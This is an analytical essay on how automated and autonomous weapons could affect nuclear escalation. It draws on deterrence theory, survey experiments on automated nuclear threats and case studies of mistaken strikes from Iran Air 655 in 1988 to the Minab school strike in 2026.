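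Suppose that one government would lose 10 units by backing down and its opponent would lose 20, while each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The first government should accept a risk of war of up to 1 per cent to avoid backing down, and its opponent should accept up to 2 per cent. A step that creates a risk of 1.5 per cent would therefore make the first government give way, although neither would choose war. In practice neither side knows the other's limit, so both may continue. Ten such steps would together create a 14 per cent chance of war.

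An automated weapon could create this kind of risk, or make retaliation nearly certain. Leys's third scenario involves American troops in South Korea, who cannot stop a full invasion but whose deaths would almost force the United States to fight. If robots replaced them, South Korea might doubt the American promise, because losing robots would create much less domestic pressure to fight. Leys considers programming the robots to attack North Korea once enough of its soldiers had crossed the border, and to cut their own communications then so that no president could call them off. This would make the promise more credible, but a software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war that neither country wanted.

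The Soviet Union built a partly similar system for nuclear war, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker, who made the final decision. Historians disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A secret system cannot deter an attack, so the fact that Soviet leaders never announced it suggests that they wanted to guarantee retaliation more than to frighten anybody.

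### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when a computer will carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version he keeps the decision for himself, and in the other he announces that AI will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm his order in both versions. In the second, they also confirm that Russia has switched the system on.

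The first study, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the British public. Those who read about the automated threat thought nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points more likely on average, if NATO crossed Putin's line, than those who read about the threat under human control. Twenty per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many felt bound by Britain's NATO commitment or thought Russia was bluffing.

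A repeat of the experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording that no longer said a computer instead of Putin would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their support for crossing the line was too small to rule out chance.

The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 British members of parliament. Because the sample was small, each of them saw both versions, in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, so the automated threat reduced their support even though they did not think it more likely to lead to a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or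 may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from a machine. The study did not test either explanation. Seeing both versions also made the contrast obvious, which may have encouraged some of them to give different answers.

In the first study, automation also added more than 13 points to people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO respected the line. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident might make a target more willing to give in. But Schelling's point about assurances suggests that backing down should be attractive only if it makes the target safer. If automation raises the risk by about the same amount whether NATO crosses the line or respects it, respecting the line reduces the risk by no more than it did before. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO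 gave way, or they may have found the whole situation more frightening.

The automated threat did not significantly increase the public's fear of Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Any nuclear threat already made these attitudes so strong that they could hardly strengthen further. A leader might conclude from these results that automation brings some advantage in a crisis with little extra political downside, but the experiments removed the main practical obstacle by telling all participants that the system was on. In reality, a target would have to decide whether Russia had built such a system, activated it and left itself no way to override it, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt on these points could weaken the threat.

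### How a conventional failure could reach nuclear forces

Few governments are likely to automate a nuclear launch, but an error by a conventional weapon could still affect nuclear forces. This could happen most directly through equipment that serves both kinds of force, such as China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A drone whose software recognises the launcher from the air cannot see which warhead is inside, so it could destroy part of China's nuclear force while working as designed. Satellites and command networks can also serve both kinds of force. In Leys's fifth scenario, the two countries destroy much of each other's communications within days, and each might wonder whether the other was preparing a nuclear attack.

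Speed can also raise the risk of nuclear war indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the fear that a country could lose a fast conventional war before its leaders had time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Leaders with this fear might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles and before any have landed. They might also pre-delegate, which means they authorize lower commanders in advance to launch. Either policy would make a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983 more dangerous. An automated exchange that destroyed a dozen ships in ten minutes could push leaders toward these policies even if no nuclear weapon was involved.

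Autonomous surveillance could have a similar effect. Drones might follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and underwater sensors might detect missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters. A country that feared losing these weapons would have a reason to use them early. If an underwater drone lost contact with its owner and strayed into an area where a rival's missile submarines patrolled, the rival might well think that a hunt for its submarines had begun.

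Horowitz doubts that such a hunt would succeed. An attacker would have to track many trucks across a large country at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. He also points out that nuclear-armed countries already plan for losing a conventional war quickly. These objections make a successful disarming strike unlikely, but they do less to prevent a government from mistakenly fearing one.

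### Why states may keep control

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that governments will act against their own interests. Militaries do not want weapons with serious safety flaws, because such weapons do not work. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict becomes nuclear. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such weapons. AI might reduce the danger if it detected missile launches sooner and gave leaders more time to think.

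Horowitz's main prediction is that countries will have more reason to accept the risks of automation if they fear losing their weapons or leaders in a nuclear first strike. A country confident in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can wait when it receives an alarm, so it has little reason to take those risks. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to take them. He also expects autocratic governments to take greater risks with automation, because they distrust their own soldiers and might welcome a machine that cannot disobey.

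Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" to the argument. It has a very large nuclear arsenal, yet Putin spoke in 2018 of developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. He also grants that nobody yet has the evidence to test his prediction, because states have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems.

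Horowitz's prediction is in some tension with the experiments he ran with Schwartz, since a leader who wants to keep control may also see an advantage in appearing to have given it up. The tension eases a little because the British politicians did not find the automated threat more credible, which Schwartz and Horowitz take as a sign that the incentive to automate is limited. A leader could also try to get the benefit by bluffing, announcing an automatic system while secretly keeping the power to stop it.

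A country can also lose confidence in its second-strike forces during a crisis. It might refuse to automate in peacetime but reconsider after a rival's drones destroyed several of its mobile launchers, whether or not the rival intended it. The case against automating is weaker still for conventional weapons, where a slow response may mean losing a ship or a city within minutes. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 for that reason.

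## What past mistaken strikes and stray weapons led to

Governments have often had to respond to mistaken strikes and stray weapons, and five incidents since 1988 left a fairly full public record. None is a proven failure of a fully autonomous weapon. People chose the target in the first two and launched a missile by mistake in the third. The fourth probably involved an air-defence missile that missed, and nobody outside Russia knows whether the drones in the fifth strayed. The cases are still useful because the injured governments had to work out whose weapon it was and what its owner intended, as they would after an autonomous weapon's error.

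### Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a radar to computers that track aircraft and guide missiles, recorded its sensor data and the buttons the crew pressed. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988), the official American inquiry, compared these recordings with what the crew remembered.

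| | Aegis recordings | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder reply | A civilian code | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and rising |
| Route | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centreline | Turning into an attack position |

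The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a single transponder reply. An operator had selected the airliner on his equipment as it took off, but the zone in which the equipment listened for replies stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew then entered "F-14" in the Aegis system, which could not identify aircraft types. The label on the screen was therefore only the crew's guess, but it looked authoritative. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody followed up on this.

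The altitude error is harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A sailor then began calling out falling altitudes, eventually shouting them, although his own console showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats had the same figures in front of him but did not check them. The large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude in real time. Fogarty thought the sailor might have read out the range as if it were the altitude. Two medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation.

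The crew trusted one another over accurate data from the machine, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the altitude error might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made no difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one was not answering warnings. An autonomous weapon would have read the altitude correctly, but it might still have fired if it was programmed to treat any unidentified aircraft heading for the ship as hostile.

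The crew of the Vincennes first reported that they had shot down an F-14. The US government acknowledged the same day that the aircraft was an airliner, and President Reagan expressed regret but called the shot a proper defensive action. Much of the first detailed account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor, diving and flying faster than 500 miles per hour. The ship's report that day included the crew's figure of 7,800 feet, which was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. The Pentagon did not publish the correct data until 19 August, nearly seven weeks after the shootdown.

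Iran regarded the shootdown as deliberate, and the errors in the American account made it harder to believe that it was an accident. Iran complained to the UN Security Council and later sued at the International Court of Justice. It had few good military options after eight years of war with Iraq and heavy naval losses to the United States that April. Two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire plan that it had resisted for a year. Recent Iraqi victories were probably the main reason, but some historians think the shootdown also contributed, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. Investigators later suspected that the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in December 1988 was Iranian revenge, but the only person convicted was a Libyan.

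Nobody on the Vincennes was punished. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe put the principal blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, though he conceded in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. According to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims in a 1996 settlement, without admitting liability or formally apologising. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported two changes: redesigned displays for critical information and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Iran still held the grievance in January 2020, when President Hassan Rouhani, during a crisis with the United States, publicly reminded President Trump of the number 290, the airliner's death toll.

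### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 staff. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them, but the United States had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away.

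The fullest account of the error is *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the text of a senior American diplomat's presentation to the Chinese government. An intelligence officer in Washington had the agency's street address but needed coordinates for the bombs. The officer took known addresses on streets about a mile away, drew parallel lines across the map and wrongly assumed that the house numbers on the agency's street followed the same sequence. Soldiers use this method to find an approximate position in the field, but Pickering called it "totally inappropriate for precision targeting".

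Analysts then checked several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected buildings near the target. Because the databases drew on one another, they all still placed the Chinese embassy in the part of the city it had left in 1996, although American officials had visited the new building and its address was in the phone book. Reviewers in Europe compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that already contained the error. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong target, but missed phone calls kept his or her doubts from reaching anyone who could stop the attack. Autonomous weapons that relied on the same database would have made the same mistake, however good their software, and there might have been no officer to question the target.

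The United States and NATO called the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a mistake within a day, but China had already reached its own conclusion. At a Security Council meeting that began ten hours after the attack, its ambassador read a statement that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy (United Nations, *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest*, 1999). Crowds damaged American diplomatic buildings in several Chinese cities. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, President Clinton telephoned President Jiang Zemin on 14 May, apologised again and promised a full investigation. But the following week, an American official said that China had broken off cooperation "in pretty much every area" (USIA, *5/20 DAS Susan Shirk Worldnet on U.S.-China Relations*, 1999).

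Pickering arrived in Beijing in mid-June with maps, satellite photographs and officials who had worked on the investigation. He argued that the United States had no motive, since it needed China's help at the Security Council to end the war, and that a conspiracy could not explain database errors dating back to 1997. He also admitted that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". The Independent reported that the Chinese foreign ministry considered the explanation about an old map inadequate and that state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal.

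Pickering's argument about motive makes it unlikely that Clinton ordered the attack, but it does less to rule out a decision by lower-ranking officials. To rule that out, China had to rely on the findings of the agencies that had made the error. The accuracy of the five hits also made the American explanation less believable. In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this.

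China limited its response to protests and to suspending military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. The United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and in December to pay $28 million for the embassy building. China agreed to pay $2.9 million for damage to American missions. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the director of the CIA told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failures. In April 2000 the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The US government also updated its databases and required officials to report whenever a foreign embassy moved.

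By November 1999, relations had recovered enough for the United States and China to sign a major trade agreement. The effect on Chinese views of American power may have lasted longer. In the National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999), 13 American specialists judged that the Kosovo war had deepened Chinese leaders' anxiety about American "hegemonism". The war would have caused some of this even without the mistaken bombing, so it is hard to say how much the bombing added.

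### The BrahMos launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. It flew for nearly seven minutes and came down near Mian Channu, a town about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged some property but hurt nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons and had bombed each other's territory three years earlier.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile on radar from its launch. On 10 March a military spokesman described its path at a press conference, said it had been unarmed and asked India for an explanation. India had said nothing until then and had not used the military hotline between the two countries. On 11 March its defence ministry announced that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. The ministry called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry.

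That first explanation was incomplete at best. In August 2022 the air force announced that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. When one of them later challenged his dismissal in court, the government replied that the crew had left the electrical connectors of live missiles attached to the launcher. Officials had at first blamed the machine, and they would be more tempted to do so with an autonomous weapon, because a software fault is plausible and takes time to rule out.

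Bloomberg reported the following week, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an early assessment suggested that something was wrong. Neither government confirmed this. The radar track could support that assessment, since it showed a single missile heading for no obvious military target and no other sign of an attack. A ceasefire along the disputed border in Kashmir had also held for a year. In the Bayesian account of intent, both the evidence from the radar and the prior informed by the ceasefire pointed towards an accident, even though the two countries were enemies.

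Pakistan responded through diplomacy, summoning India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, complaining to the United Nations and publishing a list of questions. Pakistan asked why India had not warned it immediately, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and why crews kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance. It also demanded a joint investigation, but India refused, and Pakistan rejected the findings of India's own inquiry as inadequate. India paid no compensation. It said it had reviewed its procedures, but the two countries did not agree on any new safeguards. Their 2005 agreement to give notice of missile tests still covers only ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

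### The missile at Przewodów, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, as Russia fired about 90 missiles at Ukraine, a missile hit a grain-drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. For several hours, it seemed this might be the first fatal Russian strike on a NATO country. The Associated Press quoted an unnamed US intelligence official saying Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the report the next day. Ukraine's President Zelensky called it a Russian attack on collective security. Russia denied firing at the area.

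Poland put some military units on higher alert and summoned the Russian ambassador. It also considered calling for formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can do when it feels threatened. Article 5, the promise of collective defence, applies to an armed attack. NATO aircraft had been monitoring the airspace, and investigators at the site found parts of an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile that Ukraine uses. Within hours, President Biden said the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. By the following afternoon, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, had called the explosion an accident that Ukrainian air defences had probably caused.

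Poland then decided that it did not need to use Article 4. *Без статьи, но с советом*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts the incident as a use of Article 4, but NATO's own list of consultations does not include it.

Ukraine did little to calm the crisis. Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then said that he could not be certain. Polish prosecutors attributed it to Ukraine in 2023 and complained that Kyiv had not given them the evidence they wanted. UA.News' *An "Air Shield" for Warsaw* (2026), a Ukrainian article, now also attributes the deaths to Ukrainian air defence. Because Ukraine did not admit the error, it did not apologise for it, and no one is known to have been punished. NATO's secretary general said that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility because it had started the war. This allowed Poland to accept, without turning against Ukraine,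 that a Ukrainian missile had killed Polish citizens.

After the incident, Germany lent Poland three Patriot batteries, which stayed for most of 2023, and support for Ukraine continued. The crisis passed largely because NATO had its own information about the missile. If the missile had landed where NATO was not watching, Poland would have had to decide whether to believe Ukraine's false claim that Russia was responsible or accept a denial from Russia that was true but that Poland had good reason to distrust.

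### Russian drones over Poland, September 2025

During a large attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, some from Belarus. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four of them, and nobody died. It was the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap foam aircraft that Russia often sends without warheads to distract air defences.

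The public evidence does not settle whether the drones entered Poland by mistake. Russia has never said that navigation failed. Its defence ministry said that it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered talks, but it did not admit that the drones were Russian. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Poland. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that so many drones could not all have entered by mistake, but a single cause, such as jamming, could have diverted the whole group. The lack of warheads is consistent with either decoys that lost their way or a test of NATO's response that Russia did not want to turn into a war.

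President Trump said the incident might have been a mistake, and Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied publicly that it was not. Kommersant reports that Tusk still stressed that he did not consider it an attack on Poland, although he also wrote of a "drone attack". The wording mattered because NATO's Article 5 applies only to an "armed attack". By calling the incident a provocation and requesting Article 4 consultations, Poland could accuse Russia of a deliberate act without asking its allies to fight.

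During the defence, something tore through the roof of a house at Wyryki, in eastern Poland. Officials first blamed a drone, but a Polish minister later said it was probably a missile from a Polish F-16 that had missed its target. The government still held Russia responsible for the damage.

Within days NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that added fighters and air defences along its eastern border. A second incident followed on 20 November 2026, when two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. Tusk suspected a provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises in Poland, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). UA.News reports that investigators later identified all three objects as Kh-101 cruise missiles. The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland*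 (2026) reports that a Swedish fighter pilot had permission to shoot at one but held fire because he could not identify it in bad weather. An autonomous interceptor with looser rules might have stopped the missile, but it might also have hit another house.

This time Poland did not request Article 4 consultations. Its deputy defence minister's reason was that the alliance was already helping to protect Polish airspace, according to Világgazdaság's *Orosz rakéta zuhant Lengyelországra, rendkívüli ülésre hívták össze a NATO-t* (2026). Poland instead asked for more fighters and radar aircraft, and NATO ambassadors held an emergency meeting. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, avoided the question of whether Russia had acted on purpose. The incursions had changed how NATO defended its own airspace, but on 1 December Rutte said that the allies still had no consensus on shooting down drones and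 missiles over Ukraine before they reached NATO territory, according to 4Nieuws' *NAVO haalt drones boven Oekraïne niet neer* (2026).

### Ukrainian drones in Latvia, May 2026

The stray drones with the clearest political consequences in 2026 came from a friendly country. On 7 May at least two Ukrainian drones meant to attack Russia entered Latvia, a NATO member, and hit an empty tank at an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the Russian border. Nobody was injured, but the Latvian government collapsed a week later.

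Ukraine responded much as a state should when its weapons stray by accident. The day after the strike, Mediafax's *Un ministru vrea să demisioneze din cauza unor drone căzute* reported that Ukraine had offered help with air defence and promised a public apology if the drones proved to be its own. On 10 May Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that they were and said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) describes the alleged method as spoofing, or sending false navigation signals. Sybiha had warned in March that Russia was doing this to weaken support for Ukraine. Russian interference is plausible so close to the border, but Ukraine has published no proof that Russia steered these drones towards Latvia rather than just jamming them.

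It is also unclear why the drones hit an oil depot, a kind of site that Ukraine often attacks in Russia. It may have been chance. But if the drones carried software that searches for fuel tanks at the end of a flight, a navigation error could have brought them near the wrong depot and the software could then have guided them to it. No public evidence shows that they had such software, though investigators could check by examining the wreckage. If they did have it, this case would be closer to a failure of an autonomous weapon than any of the five.

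The public was angrier at the Latvian authorities than at Ukraine. Radar had detected the drones, but the military did not shoot because it could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. The crash happened at about 3.30 a.m., and the first text message to residents of the Rēzekne area went out at 4.43, according to Zougla's *Έπεσε η κυβέρνηση στη Λετονία μετά από κατά λάθος πτώση ουκρανικών drones*. Several drones had flown over southern Latvia in March without any warning to the public. Latvian officials also avoided saying for several days where the drones came from, although they reportedly had evidence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How a Ukrainian air assault on Russia led to the resignation*.

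Prime Minister Evika Siliņa forced out her defence minister, Andris Sprūds, for deploying anti-drone equipment too slowly. His party, the Progressives, withdrew its support from her coalition, and she resigned on 14 May. The drones triggered the collapse but were probably not its main cause. The coalition had been quarrelling for months, an election was less than five months away, and Siliņa's partners were angry that she had picked an army colonel to replace Sprūds without consulting them. In July an army review found some shortcomings but imposed no disciplinary penalties, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026).

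Latvia did not consider retaliating and remained Ukraine's partner, though The Irish Times' *Latvian government collapses over Russia-bound Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the crashes had worsened tensions between Kyiv and the Baltic states. Even when a country quickly and amicably admits that a stray weapon was its own, which can settle the question of intent, the government whose territory was hit may still have to explain why it did not stop the weapon. That government may want to look tougher next time. After Rēzekne, a Latvian minister has a strong political reason to order the military to fire sooner, and firing sooner raises the risk of hitting the wrong aircraft.

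### What the contained cases share

None of the six incidents led directly to a war between the weapon's owner and the injured state. The incidents differed in most of the ways that might explain why none did.

| Incident | Prior relations | Owner's first admission | Deaths | Injured state's own or allied information | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Hostile, with recent fighting | Same day, with serious errors | 290 | Limited | UN complaint and lawsuit |
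| Belgrade embassy | Tense but cooperative | Within a day | 3 | Very limited | Suspended contacts |
| BrahMos | Hostile, with a ceasefire | Two days | 0 | Radar track | Protest and demand for a joint inquiry |
| Przewodów | Close partners | None at the time | 2 | Radar and wreckage | Higher alert, then an investigation |
| Drones over Poland | Hostile | None | 0 | Radar and wreckage | Shootdowns and NATO consultations |
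| Drones in Latvia | Close partners | Three days | 0 | Radar | Resignations at home |

Good relations helped Ukraine in both of its cases, but the BrahMos incident also stayed contained, even though it involved enemies. A fast admission was neither necessary nor enough to satisfy the injured state. Ukraine made no such admission over Przewodów, and China rejected one that the United States made within a day. Four of the incidents killed two people or fewer, which must have made restraint easier, but even the one that killed 290 did not lead to a military reprisal. Outside information seems to have helped most at Przewodów, where it cleared the main suspect within a day. The allies had plenty of information about where the drones flew over Poland in 2025 but could not agree on why.

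Two other features of these incidents may matter more for autonomous weapons. Each incident ended within a night, so the government that was hit did not have to decide how to respond while the same weapon kept striking. Leaders also had at least several hours to decide. Weapons that share a flaw, or automated defences that return fire, could remove both advantages.

A simpler explanation for restraint in several cases is that retaliation would also have risked war with a stronger or nuclear-armed opponent. Iran, China, Pakistan and Poland might therefore have held back even if they had been certain that the strike was deliberate. China's response gives this some support, since it publicly treated the bombing as deliberate and still did not use force.

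The five original cases cannot establish which of these conditions keeps an incident contained. Even if prior relations, speed of admission, casualties and outside information could each take only two values, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The cases are also not a fair sample. They are famous, their governments published a good deal about them, and all five ended without a war between the two states, so there is no failure of containment to compare them with. The sample also leaves out incidents that both governments kept secret, as well as minor ones. UA.News counts at least eight incursions into Polish airspace since February 2022, including a Russian missile that spent 39 seconds there in March 2024, and most of them caused no crisis. To estimate how often mistaken strikes lead to escalation, a researcher would need a list of such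 strikes compiled without knowledge of how each one ended.

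## Lasting effects on weapons programmes, alliances and legal responsibility

A mistaken strike can also change the country that carried it out. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. American planners had put the building on a target list that they managed with Maven, by then a far larger decision-support system than the one used in Somalia. Many people suspected that AI was responsible, although no autonomous weapon had chosen the building.

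The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and firefighters, counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who counted at least 168. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who distrusted the Iranian figures because nobody outside the government had confirmed them. Drop Site's interviews partly address that concern.

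### Blaming the machine at Minab

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that within a week, military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The cause was still unknown, but AI was already one of the main suspected causes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, links this suspicion to reports that the military had used the chatbot Claude in its capture of Venezuela's president, and to a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Claude's developer, Anthropic.

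On 12 March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether AI, "including the use of Maven Smart System", had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had then checked it (Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 2026). A group of senators had asked similar questions the day before.

Six days later, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who had built the target list over many years and missed both the new walls around the school and public information about it. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. A similar error, also involving outdated databases, led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

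In September, officials who had worked on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told the Los Angeles Times that many small errors had added up. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left little time for checks. Staff cuts had reduced the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the attack, from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site. Some personnel also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault and said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

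These accounts can all be true. People kept the faulty record, and other people may have trusted it more because the software raised no warning. Automation bias meant accepting a machine's advice in the Patriot shootdowns and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, but at Minab it seems to have meant taking the lack of a warning as confirmation, although nobody had shown that the software was checking. How much each cause contributed remains uncertain, because the officials spoke anonymously about a report that outsiders cannot read, and blaming software or staff cuts may suit some of them.

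The suspicion that an AI error caused the Minab strike had political effects before anyone could say whether it was right. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes six Senate bills on military AI from May and June, and notes that officials had not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. One bill, by Senator Elissa Slotkin, would require proof that an AI system used to apply force makes errors no more often than trained human operators. Researchers do not yet have that comparison. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The quarrel with Anthropic and the raid in Venezuela had also drawn attention to military AI, so some of these bills might have appeared without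 the Minab strike.

The only published official finding came in September, when UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. But that deadline might never start to run, because the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, although officials said it had been nearly finished for months.

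Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Adam Smith, who signed the March letter, is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chair, he would have much more power to demand answers about Maven.

### Error and public support

The public had mixed feelings about military AI even before Minab. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026. It asked about three lethal and three non-lethal uses of AI. In each group, the AI either advised a person, acted with a person in the loop or acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept AI that applied lethal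 force on its own.

People who thought that AI benefits society were the most supportive of its military uses, and support was also higher among those who generally favoured military force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may believe their country cannot do without such a dangerous technology. If so, a frightening accident in another country could increase support for building similar weapons at home. But the survey measured attitudes only once, so it cannot show how an accident changes them.

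*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), an experimental study by the Prague researchers Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended strongly on how the risk of hitting the wrong target compared with the risk under human control. Among people who reason this way, much of the opposition could fade if the weapons had a good safety record, and return if that record worsened.

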